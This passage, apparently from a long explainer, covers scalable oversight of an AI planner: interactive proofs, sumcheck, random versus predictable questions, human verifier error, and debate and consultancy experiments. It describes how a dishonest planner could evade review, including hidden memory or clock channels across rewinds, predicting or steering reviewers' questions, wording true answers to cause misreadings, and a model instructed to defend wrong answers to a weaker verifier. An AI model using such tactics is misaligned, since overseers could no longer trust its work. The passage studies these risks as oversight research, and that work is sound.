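Each run asks the nurse about 1.8/ε questions, where ε is the fraction of wrong answers the review tolerates, and accepts a false result with probability at most 1/3. A review that tolerates 1% wrong answers needs about 180 questions per run. Thirteen runs use about 2,340 questions and reduce the probability of accepting a false result to less than one in a million. The review only has to be robust for the plan at hand.

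These numbers hold even if the planner has unlimited computing power, because the protocol uses no cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage now that AI is casting doubt on cryptographic assumptions. They cite recent AI-discovered results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a faster algorithm for a problem that underlies elliptic-curve cryptography, which assumes those results.

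To prepare, a program has to read the full description of the review, which takes time roughly proportional to the description's size. After that, the manager's computing time depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε. This suits an organisation that uses the same review for many plans. A hospital that moves once would save the nurse's time, but the preparation would serve only one plan.

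### Planners that keep notes elsewhere

The guarantee fails if the planner has any memory that the manager does not restore. Guan and colleagues state this explicitly for external storage. In the seating example, a planner that can write to a file could note that it gave place 12 to patient 8. After the manager restores the planner, it could read the note and give patient 23 a different place.

An AI that manages a hospital move could have many such channels, including e-mail, a shared calendar, and conversations with staff who remember what it said. Even a clock could be enough. If the planner can tell from the time whether a question is the first or the second, it can use places 1 to 20 for the first answer and 21 to 40 for the second, so the answers never clash even though it remembers nothing.

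The manager therefore needs to control the planner's machine and cut it off from the outside world during questioning. The saved state must also include any random numbers the planner uses. A hospital that rents its planner from an AI company would probably have to rely on the company to do all this.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested how much work their protocol takes on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. In place of the nurse, they used a small image classifier that predicts the digit from six pixels of an image and is right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. Each oracle query returns whether the classifier predicts a particular digit from a particular view. The full computation queries the oracle on many random views of one image and returns whether the classifier predicts the digit from more than half of them.

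The researchers selected 50 images and increased the number of views from 2^8 to 2^26, or about 67 million. They set the chance of accepting a false result at 2^-40, less than one in a trillion. The table gives medians. The last two columns compare the verifier's and prover's computing times with the time it takes to run the computation directly.

| Views | Verifier's questions to the classifier | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
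| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2^8 (256) | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 2^20 (about 1 million) | 76 | 4.0 times | 65 times |
| 2^22 (about 4.2 million) | 76 | 1.2 times | 61 times |
| 2^24 (about 16.8 million) | 78 | 0.39 times | 59 times |
| 2^26 (about 67 million) | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The number of questions hardly changes with size because the robustness hardly changes. At every size, the median computation could tolerate about 30% wrong answers, so a typical run needed no more than 80 checks. At the largest size, the verifier asked 840,000 times fewer questions than the full computation required.

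The verifier saved computing time only above about seven million views. This comparison is unfavourable to the protocol because the researchers had computed all the classifier's answers in advance, so looking up each one took a fraction of a nanosecond. If a nurse needed two minutes to answer each question, 76 questions would take about two and a half hours, while even the smallest computation, with 256 views, would take more than eight hours. The prover's roughly 60-fold overhead would also matter less, since most of the time would be spent obtaining the answers.

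Guan and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their test. They chose images whose results were already fairly robust. All the runs used honest provers, so the experiment measured the resources needed but did not test the protection against dishonest provers, which rests on the mathematical proof. The experiment also did not count the work of saving and restoring the prover, although a large AI model would have to copy its state before each question.

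A more basic problem is that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover, by asking the classifier about a similar number of random views. A manager could likewise check a random sample of corridor waits to estimate whether most are acceptable. The protocol becomes necessary when the review processes the answers further or uses early answers to choose later questions, as in the ambulance loads example, but the experiment did neither.

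A second experiment, which involved no oracle, compared the method with Flock, a state-of-the-art system for proving that a computer has carried out a calculation correctly. With rewinding, the method's prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's. Part of the gain came from avoiding hashes and part from a lower security setting. The lower setting is safe because a cheating prover cannot try out lies in private, as it could with a hash.

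### A program that consults a person

Chen and colleagues' plain-language summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning describes a human who interacts with one AI and can then verify complicated computations efficiently. But the protocols require the verifier to draw random numbers, do arithmetic in large finite fields, check codes and follow a fixed procedure over many rounds. No hospital manager could do this by hand without making mistakes, so the verifier has to be a program.

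The nurse is the oracle and answers a few hundred ordinary questions from the program, such as whether two patients can share an ambulance. The program compares these answers with the planner's. The nurse doesn't need to understand the protocol or talk to the planner. The manager has to trust that the program is correct, that the questions reach the nurse unchanged, and, in the version with rewinding, that the planner returns to its saved state.

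Someone also has to give the program an exact description of the review, including every question it might ask the nurse and the rule for combining the answers. Chen and colleagues assume the verifier has such a description and lacks only the time to follow it. They leave open how to check a planner's work when nobody can write down how to do the task.

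## Are the reviewer's questions unpredictable?

In the single-planner protocols of the last section, a program draws the questions at random. A manager who reviews a plan in conversation usually makes them up, often by following whatever sounded odd in the last answer. The four positions first differ here. If the planner can foresee what the manager will ask, questioning has no formal advantage over a written certificate. Robust reviews with a single planner also lose their guarantee, because they depend on random checks. The simplest form of debate is unaffected because the opposing AI chooses the questions, which requires no randomness.

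### Why fixed questions add nothing

Suppose the manager follows a procedure with no randomness. Each question may depend on all the answers so far, but the same answers always lead to the same next question. Arora and Barak prove in their textbook *Computational Complexity* (2007) that such a manager can check exactly the problems in NP.

Any claim in NP also has a simple interactive proof. The planner sends its certificate as a single message, and the manager checks it without asking anything.

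For the other direction, the certificate is a transcript of a conversation that ends with the manager accepting. It is short enough because the manager works in polynomial time. To check it, a reader runs the manager's procedure, computing each question, confirming that it matches the transcript, and feeding in the written answer, until the procedure reaches a verdict.

If the claim is true, completeness means that some planner can get the manager to accept, and a record of that conversation is a transcript that passes. Conversely, suppose some transcript passes. A planner could read out its answers, and the manager would ask exactly the questions in the transcript and accept at the end. Soundness means that no planner can get a false claim accepted, so the claim must be true.

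A manager who doesn't roll dice will either always or never accept a given planner's false claim, so soundness requires never. Arora and Barak point out that a manager who rolls dice but insists on never accepting a false claim is also limited to NP, because the transcript can include the dice rolls along with the answers. The manager therefore has to accept a small risk of error to check more than a document allows.

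### A planner that knows one question

In the sumcheck example, the planner claimed 2 failures when there were 3. Suppose the planner knows that the manager's first number will be 5.

The true running value after the first round would be 15. The planner looks for a straight line aX + b that passes the manager's check and also gives 15 at X = 5. Modulo 97, this means:

- a + 2b = 2, so that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total;
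- 5a + b = 15, so that the next claim is true.

The solution is a = 57 and b = 21, so the planner sends 57X + 21. The manager adds the values at 0 and 1, which are 21 and 78, and gets 99, or 2 modulo 97. At X = 5 the line gives 306, or 15 modulo 97. The planner now has a true claim to defend, so it answers honestly from then on and passes every later check, whatever numbers the manager draws.

Such a line exists for every first number except 49. This is because 49 equals one half modulo 97, and a line's value at one half is always half the sum of its values at 0 and 1.

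The planner can cheat just as well if it knows a later number. Suppose the first number is a surprise but the planner knows that the second will be 7. It starts with 2X, as in the earlier example, and the manager draws 5, so the running value is 10 when the true value is 15. The planner then sends 80X + 62. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 204, which is 10 modulo 97 and so matches the running value. Its value at 7 is 622, which is 40 modulo 97, the true value at that point. In a forty-round protocol, thirty-nine fair draws would barely protect against a planner that knew the remaining number in advance.

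### Unpredictable, secret and numerous

The planner must commit to each message before it learns the question that tests that message. The manager can reveal the question after that. In sumcheck, the manager announces each random number as soon as it is drawn. Arora and Barak describe this using Babai's characters, Arthur and Merlin. Merlin sees all of Arthur's past coin tosses but cannot predict future ones.

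Goldwasser and Sipser showed that public coins can replace secret ones, and their result covers the test for two wiring diagrams. That test seems to need secrecy, because a planner that saw the manager's coin would always name the right diagram. Their method instead turns the claim that the diagrams have different layouts into a claim about the size of a collection.

The collection contains every numbered drawing of either layout. If neither layout has any symmetry, it has 30! members when the layouts are the same and 2 × 30! when they differ. The manager openly draws a random rule that assigns a 110-bit number to every drawing, along with a random 110-bit target. The planner has to find a drawing in the collection whose number is the target, and prove that it belongs there by showing how it matches one of the layouts. Such a drawing exists at least 30% of the time if the layouts differ and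 at most 21% of the time if they are the same. The manager repeats the test and counts the successes to tell which case holds.

An honest planner can need much more computing time when the reviewer's coins are not secret. Arnon and Rothblum note in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (2021) that Goldwasser and Sipser's method can increase the honest prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor. They also prove that no general method that treats the original prover and verifier as black boxes can avoid this, even if the original prover ran in polynomial time. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Secret coins may therefore still help a real planner, although sumcheck doesn't need them.

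Asking more questions doesn't make up for predictable ones, because a thousand questions that the planner can foresee are equivalent to a longer certificate. Suppose the manager has time to examine 10 of the plan's 100 parts. If the manager picks them at random from all 100, the chance of examining a single flawed part is 10%, wherever it is. If the manager always picks from the same 40 parts, the chance is 25% when the flaw is among them and zero otherwise. A planner that knows this habit will put the flaw among the other 60, and the manager would have to start examining those parts to find it, not just ask more questions about the same 40.

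### How badly people choose at random

A manager might try to be unpredictable without dice. Angelike and Musch (2025), in *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation*, analysed data from 830 people who each tried to produce 200 random digits from 1 to 9, one every 1.5 seconds. People tend to avoid repeating a digit and to favour digits they haven't used for a while. A three-parameter model fitted to the participants' choices predicted the next digit 26.48% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. An earlier model's rate was 14.09%, and most of the improvement came from accounting for how long each digit had gone unused.

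This predictability would matter a lot in sumcheck. Suppose the manager makes up a digit from 1 to 9 in each of the three rounds, and the planner predicts each one with that 26.48% success rate. The planner needs only one correct prediction to get a false claim accepted, so the claim passes about 60% of the time (1 − 0.7352³). If the digits were drawn uniformly at random, the figure would be 30%, and with random numbers from 0 to 96 it would be about 3%. The calculation is only illustrative, since the planner would first have to see quite a few of the manager's earlier choices.

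Digits are an artificial test, but the problem probably extends beyond them. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, found the same departures from randomness when people drew from uneven distributions or ones they had just learned. They attribute the pattern to a general way of sampling possibilities, in which the mind moves from each one to another nearby. A manager who picks wards or hours "at random" may well move between nearby options in the same way.

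Some evidence suggests that having an opponent makes people less regular. Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026), in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, had nine people play rock-paper-scissors against each other in matches of 300 moves. When one player countered the other's most frequent recent move, the other's later moves tended to become more evenly spread. A few sequences were also more complex than any that people produced against a computer playing at random. The sample is tiny and the analysis doesn't establish cause. More importantly, players can tell they have become predictable because they start losing, but a manager whose questions have become predictable gets no such warning, because the answers are good.

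### How well an AI can foresee the questions

Reviewers normally follow up on what the planner says rather than try to ask random questions, so the planner has some influence over what comes next. *OnePred* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict a user's next message to a chatbot. In the test data, over half of the next messages went deeper into the same topic. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43 out of 100 when given only the latest exchange and 45 when given the whole conversation, so most of the useful information was in the latest exchange.

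With a better method of tracking the conversation and three guesses, the model matched the intent of the user's message 38% of the time on one set of public chats. That figure overstates how predictable people are, because the researchers had kept only chats whose next message looked predictable, excluding about 80% of those that had passed the basic quality filters. On the other hand, the model was predicting reactions to answers that already existed. A planner writes its own answers, and could leave a harmless detail unexplained ("we are borrowing the second generator from another site") so that the manager asks about it. The experiment did not test this kind of steering, but it's an obvious thing for a dishonest planner to try.

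Expert questioners are a closer comparison. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had language models simulate the questions of US Supreme Court justices, with three sets of questions for each of the nine justices per lawyer's opening statement. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the legal issues raised in the real hearing. However, the best one fully covered only 41%, and the real justices asked more varied kinds of question. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so a current planner would probably score higher.

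Studies of scientific peer review have found similar results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, and found that one AI reviewer covered 26.9% of the human reviewers' points and three together covered 46.3%. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a GPT model raised 46% of the essential concerns, 34% of the recommended changes and 12% of the minor concerns. It did so partly by listing more concerns per review, with a median of 36 against 11 for a human.

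*More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) describes a system that generates hundreds of possible concerns about a draft. These include much of what a panel later raises, but the system has difficulty cutting them down to a useful 32. An author needs the short list, but a planner that wants to pass a review can use the long one, because it can prepare answers to every concern on it.

None of these systems comes close to predicting a reviewer's exact questions, and sumcheck would still be safe against a planner that could only guess the topic. Ordinary questions about a plan are much more vulnerable to such guesses, because the planner can hide a flaw if it knows roughly where the manager won't look. The peer review figures also suggest that the planner will be best prepared for the questions the manager considers most important.

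### Dice, commitment and secrecy

The easiest remedy is to pick the questions with dice or software. Two ten-sided dice give a number from 00 to 99. For the small sumcheck example, the manager rolls again on 97, 98 or 99, so that every number from 0 to 96 is equally likely. The same dice can pick one of a plan's 100 parts. Software is quicker, but it needs a random number generator designed for security. The Mersenne Twister, which generated the computer's moves in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, is good enough for a game, but anyone who sees 624 consecutive full outputs can calculate all the later ones.

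Asking a chatbot for a random question does not make the question unpredictable. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested language models in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. When shown their past choices, the models alternated, filled quotas or stuck to one side. Giving them an external randomiser largely fixed this, although some still used the wrong probabilities. The paper also warns that an opponent could use experience against one copy of a model to exploit others. A planner might likewise learn the habits of an AI reviewer that many hospitals use.

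Choosing questions by dice is hard for a manager with a suspicion, who may be worried about the generator but have to ask about the laundry next. Rolling again whenever the result looks dull would defeat the purpose, because the planner could then hide its flaw in the dull parts of the plan.

Random questions also don't help if the planner can change the plan after seeing them. The planner has to hand over a fixed version, or a cryptographic fingerprint of one, before the manager draws the questions. In a protocol with several rounds, each answer has to be final before the manager draws the next question. This makes it awkward to explore alternatives. If the manager asks whether the west lift would be safer and the planner agrees, that creates a new plan, which needs new random questions.

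The manager can also draw up the questions beforehand and keep them from the planner. A list chosen at random last week works as well as one chosen at random during the review, provided the planner hasn't seen it. A list the manager wrote from experience is weaker, because the planner may be able to guess it. Either kind works only once if the planner, or another copy of it, can learn from earlier reviews. Secrecy also limits how the manager can pursue a suspicion, because discussing it in emails the planner reads, or asking the planner to gather the relevant records in advance, would reveal where the manager is going to look.

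A manager with time to spare can ask all the random questions the procedure requires and then follow any hunch they like. As long as they sign only if every random check passes, the extra questions cannot make a false claim more likely to get through. If they have time for only a fixed number of questions, each question based on a hunch replaces a random check and weakens the guarantee. This may still be worthwhile if the manager is mainly worried about honest mistakes, since an experienced manager often knows where those occur and an honest planner has not hidden them.

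## Does a person carry out the checks correctly?

Random questions protect a manager only if the manager checks the answers correctly. The theory assumes a verifier that makes no mistakes, and it treats a check as manageable if it takes polynomial time.

A polynomial-time judge is a poor model of what people can do. Someone with a pencil can solve a logic puzzle with ten clauses, although no known algorithm solves such puzzles in polynomial time as they grow. The same person cannot sort a billion names, a polynomial-time task that a computer finishes in minutes. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of the problem, whereas a manager has a fixed amount of time and attention. Supporters of debate reply that the polynomial-time judge in their theorems is only a stand-in, used to show how a procedure makes a weak judge stronger. That is reasonable for comparing procedures,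 but it doesn't show whether a manager can do the checks that a procedure requires.

In the single-planner protocols of Chen and colleagues, a program does the checking and the nurse's answers count as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead uses numbers to describe a human verifier, who can manage only a limited number of rounds and sometimes gets a check wrong.

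### Three bounds for each check

The main example is a conference schedule with ten sessions, which an AI claims has no conflicts. Before asking anything, the organiser lists 100 requirements. Ten of them, one per session, are that the session's speakers and room are available. The other 90 come from the 45 pairs of sessions, each of which must have no speaker clash and no room clash.

In each round, the organiser draws a requirement at random, asks the AI to point to the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, an organiser who makes the comparison correctly will find the conflict whatever the AI says.

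Three numbers describe a round:

- The *ideal false-pass bound*, q, is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly. If one of the 100 requirements fails, a random draw misses it 99% of the time, so q = 0.99.
- The *execution bound*, c, is a lower limit on the chance that the person does the check correctly.
- The *response bound*, a, is a lower limit on the chance that an honest AI, defending a true claim, gives an answer good enough to pass a correct check.

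The response bound can be low for harder protocols. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol completed only about 21 of 40 multi-round proof tasks.

A false claim fails a check if the person does the check correctly and the correct check exposes the error. This happens with probability at least c(1 − q), so the actual chance of a false pass is at most 1 − c(1 − q). For the schedule with c = 0.9, that limit is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991. The chance reaches this limit if every botched check passes.

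### When the evidence is enough

The organiser keeps a running evidence value that starts at 1. After each passed check, the organiser divides the value by that check's actual false-pass bound, so in the schedule example a pass multiplies it by 1/0.991, or about 1.009. The organiser accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20. The organiser rejects the claim if a check fails or the rounds run out. A question that only asks for clarification uses up a round without adding evidence.

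The rule works because, if the schedule has a conflict, the evidence never rises on average. Each check multiplies it by 1/0.991 with probability at most 0.991 and otherwise reduces it to zero. Similarly, a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 reaches £20 with probability at most 1/20, however they decide when to stop. The organiser can therefore combine checks of different strengths and stop as soon as the evidence reaches the threshold, even if the AI adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

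This protection covers one review of one fixed claim. Zhang and colleagues count a revised answer as a new claim that needs a new review, and their theorems do not limit the error over repeated revisions. If a planner submits 14 flawed versions in turn and each has a 5% chance of passing, the manager has about a 51% chance of approving at least one.

### Too few checks and too many

When a claim is true, the honest AI may still cite the wrong record in any round, or the organiser may misread a correct one. If neither happens before the evidence reaches the threshold, the organiser accepts. The probability of acceptance is therefore at least the product of a × c over all the rounds needed.

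Both products shrink as the review gets longer, which makes the reviewer less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. In one illustration, Zhang and colleagues set q = 0.2 and a = 1, and let c start at 0.985 and fall by 0.001 per round. They want to accept a false claim at most 10% of the time and a true one at least 80% of the time.

| Checks | False claim accepted at most | True claim accepted at least | Meets both targets? |
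| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21.2% | 98.5% | No |
| 2 | 4.5% | 96.9% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.04% | 91.8% | Yes |
| 11 | 0.000005% | 80.1% | Yes |
| 12 | 0.000001% | 78.0% | No |

Any length from 2 to 11 works. With less reliable checks, there may be no length that does.

Real reviewers also have to divide their effort among the checks. If the total effort is fixed, a longer review leaves less for each check, so c falls as well. In a second illustration, raising the total effort from 20 to 180 units extends the longest acceptable review from four checks to ten, while the shortest stays at two.

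These guarantees may be quite pessimistic, because they assume that a check done incorrectly always passes a false claim and always fails a true one. For example, a tired manager who marks a check as passed without doing it creates a serious risk if the plan is bad, but does no harm if the plan is good.

### A hundred requirements and time for twenty

The organiser has time for 20 checks. With c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the evidence reaches 20 only after 332 passes on random draws. Twenty passes bring it to about 1.2, so the organiser rejects the schedule whether or not it has a conflict.

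Making 332 checks is also more than three times the work of checking the whole list once. An organiser who checks all 100 requirements once, with c = 0.9, misses a single conflict at most 10% of the time. Going through the list twice takes 200 checks and reduces that to at most 1%. Random draws do worse because they repeat some requirements and skip others.

The main problem here is that each draw has only a 1% chance of landing on the conflict, so even an organiser who never made a mistake would need 299 rounds. Human error matters much more when the claim is true. Over 332 rounds, the guaranteed chance of accepting a conflict-free schedule is 0.9^332, or less than one in a quadrillion. The organiser could check every apparent conflict a second time before rejecting. If mistakes on the two checks are independent, this raises the guarantee to about 2.5%, but the review then needs 369 rounds.

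A stronger check can tolerate the same rate of human error. Suppose the manager runs the small sumcheck example by hand and gets the whole run right 90% of the time. A correct run misses a false claim with probability at most 3/97, and allowing for the manager's errors raises that bound to about 12.8%. Two runs with fresh random numbers reduce it to less than 2%, and if the planner always answers properly, a true claim passes both at least 81% of the time. Random draws from the schedule are only spot checks and lack the algebra that makes sumcheck so effective. A program that compared all 100 requirements with the records would be better than either kind of questioning.

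### Making room for follow-up questions

An organiser who has just found something odd about Lee will want to ask about Lee next. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for mixing such follow-ups with random draws. Before each round, the organiser fixes a probability λ of using a random reference check, and a random choice then decides which kind of question to ask. If a correctly executed reference check exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ, then

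q = 1 − λρ, and the actual false-pass bound is 1 − cλρ.

For the schedule, ρ is 1/100. The AI sees the question but is not told whether it came from the random list or the organiser asked it out of curiosity, so it cannot reserve careful answers for the random checks.

| Share of random draws (λ) | Execution bound (c) | Actual false-pass bound | Passes needed for δ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
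| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 299 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.991 | 332 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.995 | 598 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9982 | 1,663 |

If every check is carried out correctly, reserving half the rounds for random draws doubles the number of rounds required from 299 to 598. About 299 of those will be random draws, so the follow-ups don't reduce the number of random draws needed. To count a follow-up towards the requirement, the organiser would need a separate bound on how often that kind of question misses a false claim, which isn't available when the question is chosen on a hunch.

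### Five small checks or one large one

Small checks do better in the paper's other main example, where a planner claims to have multiplied two 20-by-20 tables. The targets are to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time.

The reviewer can multiply the tables directly and compare the results. This check is exact, so q = 0, but it is demanding. Zhang and colleagues put c at about 0.938, so the reviewer accepts a wrong product with probability up to 0.062, which is above the target. Alternatively, the reviewer can run five rounds of Freivalds' random check. Each round would miss a wrong product up to half the time even if the reviewer made no mistakes, but the rounds are easier and their error bounds multiply. Five rounds accept a wrong product with probability at most 0.033 and a correct one with probability at least 0.911. Five is the only number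 of rounds that meets both targets, because four could accept a wrong product too often and six could reject a correct one too often.

Only the values of q come from mathematics. The response bound of 0.99 for each small check is an assumption, and the values of c come from an illustrative formula:

c = f × e^(−ℓ/r)

Here f increases with effort and expertise, ℓ is the mental load of the check, and r increases with expertise. The paper assigns direct multiplication a load of 0.20 and the small checks loads of 0.010 to 0.014 each. If the load of direct multiplication were 0.10, a person using it would accept a wrong product with probability at most 0.034 and a correct one with probability at least 0.966. Direct multiplication would then meet both targets, and the small checks would have no advantage.

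The assumed loads seem to favor the small checks. Five rounds take 11,700 arithmetic operations, three-quarters of the 15,600 for direct multiplication, but their loads add up to only 0.06, less than a third of the 0.20 for direct multiplication. Both options use the same exact arithmetic tool, so the number of operations may not determine how hard the work is for a person. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that counting operations doesn't measure mental load, and that nobody has tested whether people can do the proposed checks reliably.

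Even if the assumed values are right, the example supports using small checks rather than conversation, because the reviewer could run all five rounds on a written table without the planner.

### True answers that are hard to check

The execution bound has to hold after every possible conversation and against every planner strategy, including telling the truth in a way that makes the check harder. This is probably the hardest condition in the model to satisfy.

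Suppose the planner has detected Lee's conflict. When the organiser asks whether Lee can attend both sessions, it could answer that the keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 local time and that the panel starts at 09:15 UTC. Both statements are true, but if local time is an hour ahead of UTC, the panel starts during the keynote. A hurried organiser may overlook the different time zones, see a gap between the sessions and record a pass.

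The planner needs to do this for only one requirement. If the organiser gets the other 99 comparisons right every time and this one right half the time, their average success rate is 99.5%, but the relevant value of c is 0.5. An organiser who had planned for c = 0.9 and stopped after 332 passes would accept the schedule about 19% of the time instead of the intended 5%. If the wording fooled the organiser every time, no number of checks would help.

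The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found the same difficulty in debate, where the manager may have only one judgement to make but the AIs choose which one. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains that people may rarely be wrong about the questions they normally receive, but trained debaters could steer towards the few that people get wrong. One proposed remedy lets the AI attacking a claim replace the human's answers on a small share of questions, so that an argument can win only if it survives those errors. But someone still has to decide which set of questions to measure that share against, and many of those questions have no known right answer to compare with.

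A planner can exploit the reviewer's weaknesses without meaning to. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training an AI on human approval concentrates its remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but the argument also applies to a planner whose training rewarded plans that managers approved.

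The organiser can limit the planner's freedom. Zhang and colleagues require every message to follow a fixed format and length limit, and they suggest displaying records together or providing a tool to compare them. A program could also fetch the two entries directly from the records and show both in local time, so the planner would have no control over the wording. This works well for timetables but less well when the answer is an argument.

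### Judging an argument one step at a time

An experiment by Ought (2020), a research organisation, gives some idea of how reliably people judge small steps of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against them. Each judge saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. The combined verdict was "true" only if every step passed.

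At least four people judged each of the 207 steps in 49 arguments. They often disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, since most average estimates were above 50%, even for false claims that the experts had invented.

The combined verdict depended heavily on the rule Ought used to turn several estimates into a pass or a fail. The best rule, chosen after seeing the results, accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so 69% of its verdicts were right. Two other rules were right 59% and 55% of the time. Calling every claim false would have been right 51% of the time.

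The arguments averaged 4.2 steps, so accepting 10 of 24 true claims corresponds to a success rate of roughly 81% per step. Like a × c, this figure includes mistakes by both the judges and the people who wrote the arguments. To accept a true claim 90% of the time, a five-step review needs a success rate of about 98% per step.

The false claims that the judges accepted show how accurate evidence can mislead. One was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, supported by genuine quotations from the review that called them "kids" and "brats". But the reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom was a college graduate. The judges saw only short extracts, and the evidence about the activists' ages was too scattered for a short rebuttal.

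Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one of the rules. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked that part of the claim had no support.

This was an exploratory study, and judging irony in a film review is much harder than comparing two times in a timetable. Still, the study is evidence against assuming that a step is easy to check because it is small. A hospital plan contains both kinds of step. Checking that "the generator arrives before the lift is switched off" is like comparing times in a timetable, while checking that "the ward can cope with one nurse fewer for an hour" is closer to judging irony.

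### Language models as verifiers

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, use a language model as the verifier. One model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. A second model accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest claim. The verifier has no prescribed checks and no evidence threshold, so Sedoc and colleagues say the formal guarantees do not carry over. They ask instead whether the answers the verifier accepts without revision are right more often than the others.

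Zhang and colleagues tested three pairs of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 93.5% of the answers accepted without revision were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. For a pair of OpenAI models, the figures were 97.6% and 62.8%. For a pair of Google models, they were 97.3% and 90.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

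They also tested deliberate deception. Sonnet received the right answer to each question but had to defend a wrong one, and Haiku did not know this. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases, or 6.1%. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 cases, or 9.1%. The difference may be noise. Neither rate is an estimate of q, because soundness has to hold against every strategy and Sonnet was following simple instructions. A model trained to deceive this particular verifier might do much better.

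The results were weaker on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge:

| Prover and verifier | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged | Right first answers accepted unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32.1%) | 24 of 96 (25.0%) |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (36.9%) | 158 of 215 (73.5%) |

Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. A manager reviewing the electrical part of a hospital plan could easily do the same, questioning other details but not the wiring.

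No people took part in these tests, so they don't provide a value of c for human reviewers. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues propose randomly assigning reviewers to one large check, a set of small checks with the evidence already supplied, or the same small checks with evidence on request. Comparing the first two groups would show whether smaller checks help, and comparing the last two would show whether letting reviewers request evidence works better than supplying it.

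## Do people judge better by questioning an AI than by reading it?

The verifier in an interactive proof follows a protocol that specifies exactly what to ask, but a manager discussing a plan with an AI has no such protocol. Only experiments can show whether the discussion improves the manager's judgement.

Researchers designed most of the relevant experiments to test debate, so the results answer this question only indirectly. The experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and a human judge questions it. The assigned answer is usually wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time.

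### Questioning one AI or reading two

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technical facts that few non-experts know. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or only funded research into them and then lost interest. Participants chose between two answers, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, went through a debate or a consultancy, and then answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued in both formats, over three rounds of up to 100 words per turn. Participants could not use the internet, books or chatbots.

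Carro and colleagues say that the judge asks the questions in a consultancy, and they ran the consultancies on a chat platform, so participants apparently questioned the AI themselves, whereas they only read the debates.

| | Questioned one AI (80 people) | Read a debate (92 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 people | 19 people |
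| Changed from right to wrong | 18 people | 4 people |
| Mean confidence | rose from 57 to 73 | rose from 58 to 68 |

People who questioned one AI corrected their mistakes about as often as people who read a debate. The groups differed mainly in how often people gave up a right answer they had started with. This happened to 18 of 41 people who questioned the AI and 4 of 38 who read a debate. Those who questioned the AI also became much more confident without becoming more accurate.

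These are small groups, and the other participants took part in variations on debate. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the final scores, 48.8% and 57.6%, about one time in four. The debate group also didn't clearly do better than chance, and it started lower, which left it more room to improve. The experiment also changed two things at once. Only the people who read had a second AI to expose errors, so we can't tell from the results whether asking questions helped or hurt.

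In another of the experiments, small groups discussed a debate after reading it. Their mean confidence also rose, from 66 to 71, while their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Carro and colleagues also combined the separate answers of three people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to the more confident ones. The combined answers were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. A hospital that can assign three managers to review a plan may therefore do better to collect their verdicts separately than to hold a meeting.

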